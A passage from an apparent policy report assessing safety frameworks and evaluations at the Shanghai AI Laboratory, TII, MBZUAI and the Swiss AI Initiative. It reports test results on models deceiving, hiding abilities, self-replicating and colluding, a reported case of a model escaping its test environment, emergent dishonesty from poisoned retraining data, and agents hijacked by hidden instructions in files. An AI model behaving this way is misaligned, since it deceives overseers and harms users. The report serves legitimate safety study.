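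The framework has had some effect as advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is a companion for open-weight models that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, worked on with Concordia AI. It adopts the same red and yellow lines. According to AI Frontiers, neither Z.AI nor any other Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments by the time the laboratory's framework came out. Companies now at least have a framework to copy, so they can no longer use not knowing how to begin as an excuse.

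The companion also identifies a problem with applying the original framework to the laboratory's own models. Tse and colleagues point out that many of the framework's procedures assume that the developer can restrict access to a model, watch how people use it, or withdraw it. The developer can do none of these once the weights are open, and if one person removes the safeguards from a copy, that copy can spread to many others. Tse and colleagues conclude that tests before an open release should trigger precautions earlier than they would for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

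Their companion paper leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. This is debatable for loss of control, because a company can switch off a dangerous model on its own servers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The July 2025 study

The laboratory published its first test results in the same month as the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, 13 of them with open weights, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers first measured each model's general abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and then tested the model in seven risk areas.

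In cybersecurity, the laboratory's researchers tested whether models could find hidden data on practice servers or carry out an attack without help. In biology and chemistry, they asked models to find errors in laboratory procedures and answer questions about hazardous substances, and recorded how often the models refused. They also tested whether models could change people's opinions, lie under pressure, hide their abilities, pursue a secret goal during AI research, copy themselves to other machines, or commit fraud together.

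| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green for all models |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green for all models |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most |
| Biology and chemistry | Could be yellow for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone |

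No model crossed a red line. The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because it is a systemic risk, which depends on more than a single model's abilities. They could not rule out the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said that a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling, a step-by-step study of how someone might cause harm with a model's help. This was reasonable to admit, because a model can know a lot about toxins without being much use to someone who has no laboratory, and exam questions cannot measure how useful it would be.

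Newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This comparison is the closest the laboratory has come to testing the AI-45° Law with data, and it supports Yang and colleagues' complaint that safety is falling behind.

### The February 2026 study

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with 13 newer models. Their developers included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from the United States and Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu AI from China. The update covered five risk areas and left out biology, chemistry and collusion.

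They tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in 32 simulated environments of four kinds, ranging from a single flaw on one machine to a defended system. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, exploited 59% of the single flaws but scored only 0.335 out of 1 overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.280 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.012. Models struggled to identify the vulnerable machines when most were not vulnerable, and none completed a full multi-stage attack.

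The laboratory's online summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, contradicts itself on one important result. The text says that every model failed against defended systems, but the table gives three of them a score of 0.333. The overall scores are consistent only with the table, so the text is probably wrong. The mistake makes the models look less dangerous than the laboratory's own data suggest.

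In the persuasion tests, models shifted the other side's opinion 82% to 99% of the time and manipulated simulated votes in 65% to 94% of attempts. Liu and colleagues describe the new part of this work as one AI model persuading another. Language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so these rates may be much higher than the models would achieve with people.

In another experiment, a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when between 1% and 5% of its retraining data was bad. This matters to anyone who builds on another developer's model, as the laboratory does, because a small fault in a large dataset is easy to miss.

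Liu and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the risks. They had one AI agent attack a system while another repaired it, and after several rounds the defence succeeded about 90% of the time. Extra training reduced the effect of manipulation by up to 62%. Reminders to be careful gave only superficial protection when agents learned unsafe shortcuts from their own experience. Results like these are useful to other developers whether or not the laboratory applies them to its own models.

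### How much the two studies show

A green result depends partly on how well the researchers can get a model to perform. Another team with better software around the same model might get it to complete an attack that failed in Shanghai. In all such tests, a model's failure is therefore weaker evidence than its success.

The test results also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 the laboratory still judged that current models had limited ability to carry out attacks on their own. Paul Triolo, in the conference notes by Graylin and colleagues, reports that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment that summer and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A framework that relies on early warnings needs new tests at least as often as developers release new models.

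The online summary of the February study gives many scores but assigns no zones. It reports that a model persuades its partner 99% of the time, but not whether this calls for stronger safeguards or a suspension. Without zones to turn measurements into decisions, the study is closer to an ordinary benchmark.

All 31 models were already in use when the researchers tested them, so the results came too late to delay a release, but they could still persuade a developer to add safeguards. None of the 31 was the laboratory's own, although InternLM had been available for about two years when the first study began, and Intern-S1 came out in 2025, well before the second study stopped accepting models on 31 January 2026.

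There may be an innocent reason, since readers could suspect a laboratory of favouring its own model if it published that model's score beside those of its rivals. In that case, the results would most obviously belong in the model's own report.

### What the Intern reports contain

*Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model for scientific work that the laboratory considers a step towards AGI. The model has 241 billion parameters and accepts text, images, molecular structures and measurements taken over time. The laboratory trained it on 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than half from scientific fields, and then released the weights.

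The Intern-S1 report mentions safety in two places in its account of the training. When the developers had several possible answers to a training question, they chose the best by criteria such as accuracy, fluency and safety. Safety was also one of the eleven categories of text examples they considered for the training mixture, along with subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. They therefore made some effort to teach the model safe behaviour, but the report does not give the size of the safety category or any measure of whether that effort worked. It compares Intern-S1 with other models on eight general and nine scientific benchmarks, none of which tests safety.

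Intern-S1-Pro, the 2026 successor, has a trillion parameters and covers more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials science, the life sciences and earth sciences. It can also act as an agent that plans and carries out scientific work by itself. Its report includes results from 21 main benchmarks but no safety test, no assessment under the framework, and no account of how the laboratory decided the model was fit for release.

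The laboratory is most enthusiastic in its reports about the abilities it treats with most suspicion in its framework. On a set of biological tasks, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5, compared with 12.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10.2 for GPT-5.2. On a chemistry test with small molecules, it scored 74.8, compared with 58.3 for the best rival. These benchmarks measure legitimate skills, such as predicting how stable a protein is, and a high score does not mean that the model could help anyone make a weapon. But in July 2025 the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone in biology and chemistry for most of the models it tested. It then built models that beat the leading commercial ones on several tests in those fields, and the 2026 study did not cover either field again.

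In the yellow zone, a developer has to control how people use the model, which is impossible with open weights. If the laboratory had assessed Intern-S1 and put it in the yellow zone for chemistry, its own framework would have given it a reason not to release the weights. Detailed threat modelling might equally have put the model in the green zone. The laboratory could then have published a good argument for the release, but neither report contains one.

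Safety tests of related models cannot replace tests of Intern-S1. The July study tested Qwen3-8B, the base for a smaller version of Intern-S1. The February study tested a later version of the large Qwen3 model on which Intern-S1 is based. But Tse and colleagues warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless, and Intern-S1 went through a great deal of further training, much of it on chemistry and biology.

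Lack of resources is not a convincing explanation either. Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that the shortage of computing power leaves laboratories with less for safety tests. This may be true of many developers, but the Shanghai laboratory had enough to test 13 models from other organisations. Testing one more would have taken few extra resources, since the laboratory had already written the questions.

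The laboratory may have tested the Intern models and published the safety results in a separate document, as some developers do, or kept them private. But someone reading the Intern-S1-Pro report could not tell whether anyone had checked the model for severe risks.

The author lists offer a small clue about how the laboratory organises this work. Liu and colleagues' paper has 21 authors and the Intern-S1-Pro report has well over a hundred, but only Zhou is on both lists. Safety researchers may have helped the Intern team without being listed as authors, and some separation is healthy. But if the two groups do work separately, Zhou may be the only person with both the knowledge and the authority to insist that one group test the other's model.

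| Sign | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Published with Concordia AI; unclear whether it binds the laboratory |
| Safety results for its own models | None in the reports on Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro; unknown elsewhere |
| Person or board able to stop a release | Unknown |
| Staff or budget for safety | A centre for safe and trustworthy AI; 21 authors on the 2026 study; budget unknown |
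| Channels for raising concerns | Unknown |
| Independent checks | Unknown; outsiders can test the open weights after release |

The laboratory has produced far more safety work than BIGAI or BAAI, but most of it is research on other developers' models. The multitask model predicts this pattern for an institute whose targets reward papers and benchmark scores. The laboratory's targets are unknown, so the match could be a coincidence. Its researchers may simply find it more interesting to test the most powerful models, which belong to companies.

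### Developer, evaluator and author of the standards

According to Triolo, the laboratory has four roles at once: it develops frontier models, receives government support for research, operates commercially, and could evaluate its competitors' models. It has another role through Zhou, who chairs the AI safety group of China's national standards committee. The laboratory is also a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

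Triolo makes a good case that building models helps people evaluate them. An evaluator who only types questions into a finished product sees very little of how it works. People who have trained a large model know how its behaviour changes with different settings, how safety training affects its other abilities, and how test questions can leak into the training data and inflate its scores. They can also examine the model's internal data and copies saved during training. The laboratory has used this experience to build OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks that is also available to other researchers.

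Triolo also thinks that Zhou's team has moved away from treating safety mainly as content control. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Zhou presented a process that tests a model's abilities, safety and tool use together, from development onwards. Engineers who have trained models themselves are more likely to design a testing process that other engineers can follow.

However, an evaluator can gain this experience without selling or releasing models. A testing institute can hire people who used to train models, just as governments recruit bank inspectors from banks. It can also train small models for practice. The argument shows that evaluators need engineering skill, not that they should compete with the developers they evaluate.

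The laboratory has a reason to judge rivals too harshly, because their bad results make its own Intern models look better. But Intern-S1 depends on Alibaba's Qwen3, so the laboratory also has a reason to stay on good terms with Alibaba and be too lenient with its models, which it tested in both studies. There is no evidence that either interest changed a result, but an outsider cannot tell, and a company that scored poorly could easily dismiss its score as biased.

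The laboratory already runs its own tests to compare its models' capabilities with those of its rivals. It tested Intern-S1-Pro partly with OpenCompass and partly with AgentCompass, a tool it had developed but not yet released, so outsiders could not immediately reproduce all the results. This is common among developers and does little harm when the tests cover mathematics. It would be much more worrying if the laboratory used such scores to decide whether a model was safe to release.

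Access is another problem, because an evaluator can delay a dangerous release only if it sees the model beforehand. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Without the power to demand models, the laboratory depends on companies' goodwill, and a company might hesitate to show its best unreleased work to a competitor.

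Zhou's position on the standards committee has similar advantages and risks. Someone who has run large training projects is less likely to approve a standard that nobody can meet, but he could also write rules that suit his own laboratory. For instance, the report on Intern-S1-Pro would fail a standard that required safety results in every model report. Standards committees in most industries include people from the organisations that have to comply, and they usually handle this conflict of interest by having many members and publishing drafts for comment. It would be more troubling if Zhou's group also decided whether an Intern model met the standard, because he would be assessing his own work, like the NASA division chief with three safety roles.

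The laboratory could keep most of the benefits of its mixed roles by letting another organization test its models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed its own tests for severe risks and answers to a different city government. It could receive each new Intern model a few weeks before release, with the right to publish its findings. The laboratory could test models from Beijing's institutes on the same terms. If this exchange led the laboratory to delay an Intern release or keep a model's weights private, that would be better evidence of its safety culture than another study of its rivals.

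## Two Abu Dhabi institutes: the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI

Abu Dhabi has two state-backed institutes that train general-purpose models and give away the weights. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models, and the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models. Unlike the institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, TII signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, so outsiders can check whether it kept that promise. MBZUAI did not sign the pledge, but it publishes detailed results on how its models fail.

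### TII's place in government

TII is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body that oversees technology research in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to TII's *Falcon Team* page. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the country's president on strategic research and advanced technology.

Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* credits Abu Dhabi with "agile decision-making at a government level". Such speed could help safety, because an official that close to the president could probably stop a dangerous release within a day. But a researcher whose warning the council rejected would have almost nobody else to appeal to. It is unclear who at the council sets Falcon's targets or who approves a release.

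The only public funding figure seems to date from February 2024, when TII announced that it was committing $300 million to the Falcon Foundation, a new non-profit for open-source generative AI (*UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'*, 2024). This shows that the institute has a lot to spend, but not how much the council pays it, for how long or on what conditions.

TII's commercial offshoot, AI71, sells AI products to businesses. Amazon (2025) announced a partnership in which TII contributes its language models, AI71 builds agents, and Amazon's cloud division helps both reach customers abroad. It is unclear how much of AI71 belongs to TII or its staff.

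The government is also a customer. Abu Dhabi's public services platform, TAMM, adopted Falcon, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (DGE). A government that uses a model to answer residents' questions has good reason to check that the answers are correct and polite, but less reason, as a customer, to check whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

### What TII advertises

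In October 2026 TII launched three small models, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) described. Falcon-Emirati is a language model with 7 billion parameters for the Emirati dialect of Arabic. One of the others turns speech into text, and the other reads Arabic documents. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on a dialect test covering everyday speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, higher than every other open model in the comparison.

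Al Bannai said that having these abilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to set its own priorities. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, also presented the launch as a step towards sovereign AI, meaning AI a country controls without depending on foreign suppliers. The newspaper's account contains no safety results, which is normal for a product launch, and this 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to pose severe risks.

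The technical report *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that matches or beats reasoning models two to seven times its size. The model scored 88.1% on a well-known 2024 mathematics competition. Its developers included some safety examples in its training, grouped with chat, instruction following and software tool use.

TII's researchers also evaluated the model's safety, but they reported the results in the last of five appendices, after a description of the capability benchmarks. Many developers do the same, and it doesn't mean they are careless. But the abstract and the list of contributions cover only reasoning scores and computing requirements, presumably the results TII expects to be judged by.

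### What the Seoul signatories promised

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 included TII, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes all 16 as companies, but TII is a government research institute.

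The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the developer would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also had to explain how the developer chose these thresholds and give specific examples.

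Under the rest of the pledge, a developer assesses its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and continues only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a developer decides that outsiders should not have access to a model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Halfway through training, its model succeeds in one of ten practice attacks. The developer could monitor how customers use the finished model and block suspicious requests. If its own testers can still get past the blocks, the pledge requires it to withhold the model, even if a minister has already announced the launch date.

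Signatories also promised to assign roles and sufficient resources to this work and to report publicly on how they carry it out. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

### TII's missing framework

TII does not seem to have published a safety framework, so it has no public thresholds either. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks kept by METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, names TII as one of six signatories that had not published one. METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), still did not include TII in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

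TII has probably not broken the part of the pledge about releasing dangerous models, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No recent Falcon model comes close. The 7-billion-parameter models of 2026 are good for their size, but they are a small fraction of the size of leading developers' models.

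The defence is weaker for the framework itself. TII knew the size of its models when it signed, and a developer needs thresholds before it trains a dangerous model. The institute also used to present Falcon as a frontier model. DGE's announcement describes Falcon 180B, an earlier model with 180 billion parameters, as one of the most powerful in the world. If TII thought the deadline no longer applied to it, it could have published a page saying so and stating what model size or capability would change its view. METR has written a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier.

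TII may have internal thresholds. Ray O. Johnson, identified in a Computer Weekly article quoting him as TII's chief executive, says Abu Dhabi has focused "from the outset" on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". But the Seoul commitments were meant to let outsiders check such statements.

### How G42 kept the same promise

G42, which sells AI and cloud computing, published its framework in February 2025, just before the summit in France (The National, 2025). The non-profits METR and SaferAI helped write it.

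G42 has set thresholds for a model's ability to help develop biological weapons and to automate cyberattacks. It may later add thresholds for models that act on their own or manipulate people. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protection, which G42 grades on two separate four-level scales.

G42 has one scale of safeguards against misuse by customers and another against theft of the weights. At the second level of the misuse scale, for example, it filters users' requests and watches for unusual behaviour in real time. On the theft scale, which has four levels, G42 would consider an open release only at the lowest, for models that pose no significant security risk, and it controls access to the model from the second level upwards.

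G42 also promised regular audits, an annual transparency report, and a governance board to oversee compliance and handle incidents. According to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*, it simultaneously launched a public leaderboard for models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. These are promises and plans, and it would be much better evidence that the framework works if G42 had restricted a model because of a test result.

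### Ownership, customers and the cost of a framework

G42's link to Microsoft may explain part of the difference. Stickings reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the Seoul summit. Microsoft also signed the commitments and published its own framework. An investor with its reputation at stake can press a company on safety, and a company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to show them a safety framework. TII, by contrast, answers mainly to a council that wants Emirati models.

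But TII also had a large American partner in Amazon, which signed the pledge, published a framework and was already offering Falcon models to its cloud customers. State ownership isn't enough to explain a missing framework either. TII was the only research institute among the 20 organisations that had signed by the end of 2025, but METR's list also names five companies that had published nothing by then, including the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

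A simpler explanation is that a framework would restrict TII more than G42. G42 can keep a risky model on its own servers and charge for access, so it could still make money from the model under a rule against releasing the weights. TII's declared strategy, however, is open release. In her statement for the Seoul summit, Aaraj affirmed trustworthiness and safety, and she expressed support for secure AI and a commitment to open-source language models in the same sentence. If TII adopted G42's rule, it would have to say in advance which Falcon models it would not release openly.

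All of these explanations fit the facts, and comparing only two organisations can't show which of them apply. TII may also have given the work to someone who left, or decided that small models made it a low priority.

### MBZUAI and K2-Think

MBZUAI is a university, but it trains large models itself. It is unclear how much the government pays for the university's Institute of Foundation Models, or on what terms. MBZUAI and G42 launched K2-Think together in September 2025, although the technical report lists MBZUAI as every author's affiliation. MBZUAI did not sign the Seoul commitments, and it is unclear whether G42 applied its own framework to the joint launch.

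Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) built K2-Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters, by further training an open model from Alibaba, mostly to improve its mathematics. In their paper, *K2-Think*, they called safe operation "essential for its open release" and described testing the system on 100 cases from each of several public safety benchmarks, where a score of 1 means that every response was safe.

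| Area | Average | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.99 (harmful questions) | 0.49 (physical dangers) |
| Staying safe over a long conversation | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.86 (personal data) | 0.35 (revealing hidden instructions) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Average of the four areas | 0.75 | | |

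A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. K2-Think resisted obvious jailbreaks better than indirect ones. On the test of whether it would help with cyberattacks, it scored 0.47, meaning that more than half of its responses were unsafe. The test had 100 cases, so chance could move the score by about ten points either way, but even the top of that range would be poor.

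Cheng and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these numbers next to their mathematics scores. They called the overall 0.75 a "solid" baseline, admitted that the system needed better protection against cyber misuse and jailbreaks, and released it. But they had not said beforehand which score would be too low, so the 0.47 was a reason to do more work later. A framework with such a threshold could have led them to delay the release. Outsiders found weaknesses in K2-Think soon after it was released, and there seems to be no public account of how the institute responded.

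### K2-V2 and K2-Horizon as chatbots

In December 2025 the institute released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. It published the weights and training data, and its report, *K2-V2* (2025), has a section on the model's safety problems. In November 2026 it released six more models, ranging from 0.9 billion parameters, for phones, to 375 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes these models and includes a much larger set of safety tests than the K2-Think report.

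The chatbot tests consist of 88 tasks with 16,458 prompts, and an OpenAI model grades the responses. The largest K2-Horizon model almost always refuses openly harmful requests, scoring 0.976. On a test of help with cyberattacks, where higher scores are safer, it scores 0.76. K2-Think scored 0.47, but the gap may reflect the systems' different base models or differences in how the institute graded them.

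K2-V2 and K2-Horizon have the same overall score, 0.901. The K2 team warns against reading either model's score as "safer", and its detailed results show why:

| Group of tests | Tasks | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon | Change multiplied by tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 20 | 0.967 | 0.918 | −0.98 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 9 | 0.911 | 0.828 | −0.75 |
| Answering harmless requests | 10 | 0.637 | 0.800 | +1.63 |

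If every task counts equally, the new model's greater willingness to answer harmless questions almost exactly offsets its weaker resistance to attack. K2-V2 refused too much, which would have annoyed users, so the trade may have been sensible. But a developer that looked only at the average would not notice that the model had become easier to attack. A safety framework could prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for each kind of risk.

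The team also wrote tests about the UAE. One contains harmful requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure, and K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of them. As with Chinese tests of *anquan*, one would have to read the individual questions to tell how much of this score comes from protecting officials from criticism. The results of a second test, made up of leading questions about controversial Emirati subjects, are somewhat reassuring. The team wanted balanced answers to these instead of refusals, and K2-Horizon declined 12% of them, compared with 29.5% for K2-V2.

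### K2-Horizon as an agent

K2-Horizon's safety results are much worse when it works as an agent, using a browser, running code and changing files. The K2 team gave K2-Horizon and three recent Chinese models the same 254 malicious tasks in sealed test environments and checked whether they made usable progress towards the harmful goal. In an indirect attack, the user asks for something innocent, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains hidden instructions from someone else.

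| Model | No usable help, all malicious tasks | No usable help, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.3% | 37.5% |

For example, someone might ask an agent to sort a folder of invoices, one of which contains an instruction to send the whole folder to a stranger. K2-Horizon fully refused only one of the 40 indirect attacks, and 25 ended in substantial harm or usable progress towards it. The small differences in the last column mean little with only 40 tasks, but all four models were easy to hijack.

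The K2 team thinks the model recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions. It refused 84.3% of general malicious requests that users stated openly, but 30% when the harm consisted of changing or deleting files, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. Larger models in the family were not consistently safer than smaller ones, so the team attributes the problem to the training method rather than size.

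Unlike the Intern reports from Shanghai, *K2-Horizon* draws practical conclusions from the results. It describes the larger models as suitable for chat if users add their own safeguards. For agents, it recommends human approval of important actions and limited access to files and code. It says the results do not support unattended use "at any size in the family".

The tests do not cover deception, persuasion, or help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. K2-Horizon is weaker than its rivals at expert-level science, so it may be less useful to a weapons maker than the best models. But the institute was trying to close that gap, since it trained a version for scientific reasoning and merged it into the final model. It tested carefully for rude jokes and leaked passwords, and it could have measured the weapons risk just as carefully.

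| Sign | TII | MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | None public, despite its promise | Unknown |
| Safety results for its own models | An appendix in the Falcon-H1R report | Detailed results for K2-Think and K2-Horizon, including cyberattacks but not weapons |
| Person or board able to stop a release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff or budget for safety | Unknown | A named evaluation team; no separate safety team in the K2-Horizon credits |
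| Channels for raising concerns | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent checks | Unknown | Unknown before release; outsiders can test the weights and inspect the data |

MBZUAI's reports are some evidence against the multitask model's prediction that an institute under pressure for papers and benchmark scores will run few safety tests on its own systems. They also count against the idea that institutes test only when a funder asks, unless MBZUAI's funder did ask. A likely reason for the reports is that K2's developers promote the project as open. They promise to publish everything about how they built a model, so an honest list of its faults adds to their reputation.

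The incentive encourages reporting faults much more than it encourages delaying a release. Several members of K2-Horizon's evaluation team also helped train the model, and one of the project's two leaders is on the evaluation team. They know the model well, but delaying its release would mean delaying their own work.

### Open weights and the pledge to halt

Open weights are compatible with the Seoul pledge, because a developer can still refuse to release a dangerous model. But nobody can recall weights after release, so TII and MBZUAI have to make the right decision before they release each model.

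TII should therefore also test Falcon after retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests, because someone who downloads the weights can do the same. Suppose TII decided that untrained volunteers must not be able to complete more than 30% of a dangerous laboratory procedure with Falcon's help. In the first tests they complete 20%, partly because the model refuses many of their questions. If they complete 35% with the retrained model, the pledge requires TII to withhold the weights, even though the version it planned to release had passed.

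Even then, people will find better ways to use the model over the following years, so TII would need to leave a margin for undiscovered abilities. For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers to take precautions earlier when they plan an open release. G42's rule follows this advice, because any model with a significant security risk stays closed.

Licences are a weak safeguard against unsafe use. TII released its Falcon 2 models in 2024 under a licence with an acceptable use policy, according to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024). The policy gives TII grounds to complain if a business openly misuses the model, but TII cannot see what a criminal does with a copy on a private computer. MBZUAI released the K2-Horizon models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not require anyone to follow the K2 team's advice against unattended agents.

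MBZUAI goes further than most open developers by publishing K2-Horizon's training data, code and 380 versions saved at different stages of training. This helps safety research because outsiders can search the data for dangerous material and find the stage at which an unwanted behavior appeared. The same files also make it easier to continue training from a version that has had little safety training. For today's K2 models, the benefits may well outweigh this risk, but nobody can confirm that for biological or chemical weapons until someone tests the models for those risks.

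A developer can also keep control of a model for longer by offering it on its own website first and releasing the weights a few months later, after outsiders have had a chance to attack it. MBZUAI released K2-Think's weights and put the model online at the same time. Cheng and colleagues' promise to reduce the risks they had found applied to the public version that the institute runs, so those improvements do not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

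## The Swiss AI Initiative and its Apertus models

The Swiss AI Initiative builds general-purpose language models but hasn't declared general AI as its goal, which makes it a useful contrast with the Chinese institutes. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, run it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and version 1.5 in July 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A project that isn't trying to catch up has less reason to rush a release, but its leaders may also conclude that severe risks are for other developers to address.

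### Public computers and private partners

CSCS owns the Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia processors. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the project used up to 4,096 of them at once, and about 6 million processor-hours for the larger model's main training run. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how to divide them. A project in that position has to justify its share, most easily with downloads and benchmark scores.

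The universities leave much of the operation to others. The telecom company Swisscom (2025) calls itself a strategic partner of the initiative and was among the first to run Apertus on its own platform. Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo, gives the researchers voluntary feedback from its users, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports.

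Schlag leads the project with two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut. It is unclear whether the three have the final say on a release or whether Swisscom has any influence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that their manual tests found no issue that "would have warranted the delay" of the first version. This suggests that somebody had considered what would justify a delay, but the criteria do not seem to be public.

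### What the developers count as responsible

Much of the work on responsible development went into the training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. Most developers who respect these files apply them only when they collect text, so they keep anything they gathered before an owner objected. In January 2025, the Apertus team checked the files of up to two million large domains and removed the text of all owners who had opted out, including text dating back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The team kept the text of sites whose files were unavailable.

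The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. They used a method called Goldfish loss, which excludes about one token in 50 from those the model learns to predict. If the model later begins to reproduce a passage, it hasn't been trained to predict the excluded tokens, so its output tends to drift away from the original. The method chooses which tokens to exclude based on the 50 tokens before them, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps.

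To check this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. On average, the model reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. But it recalled 22 of the 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. These texts also appear across the web with different line breaks, which put the gaps in different places, so the model could learn from one copy the words hidden in another.

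The initiative also publishes documents for the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Act's code of practice exempts free, open-source models without systemic risk from its documentation commitment, so the developers may be publishing more than they have to.

In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *APERTVS.ai*, described all this under the heading "Compliant at Scale". By November, the heading on the Initiative's *Apertus* site was "Responsible at Scale", but the text below it still covered only opt-outs, personal data and memorisation. As with *anquan*, readers have to check what "responsible" covers. Here it mostly means respect for the people whose text the model was trained on, which is valuable but has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

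### The charter

The Apertus charter, which has eleven articles on how the model should behave, is closer to those concerns. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the model not seek power or try to preserve itself.

The developers used the charter mainly to train the model on controversial subjects. They collected several answers to each of about 73,000 prompts, had an Alibaba model rate how well each answer followed the charter, and trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones. For the other 381,000 or so prompts, they used a standard scoring model that rewards qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.

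The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those who took a side agreed with each article. Few people would object to an article called "Preventing Harm", and a survey can't measure whether the model follows it. The team derived test prompts from that article, covering nine kinds of risk such as human trafficking and harmful stereotypes. They apparently derived none from Article 10, the rule against seeking power, so they trained the model to follow that rule without measuring the result.

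### Safety tests of the first version

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran five public safety benchmarks. One of them, HarmBench, contains requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime and other harms. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Model | Direct requests | Requests with jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 |
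| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3 | 8.5 |
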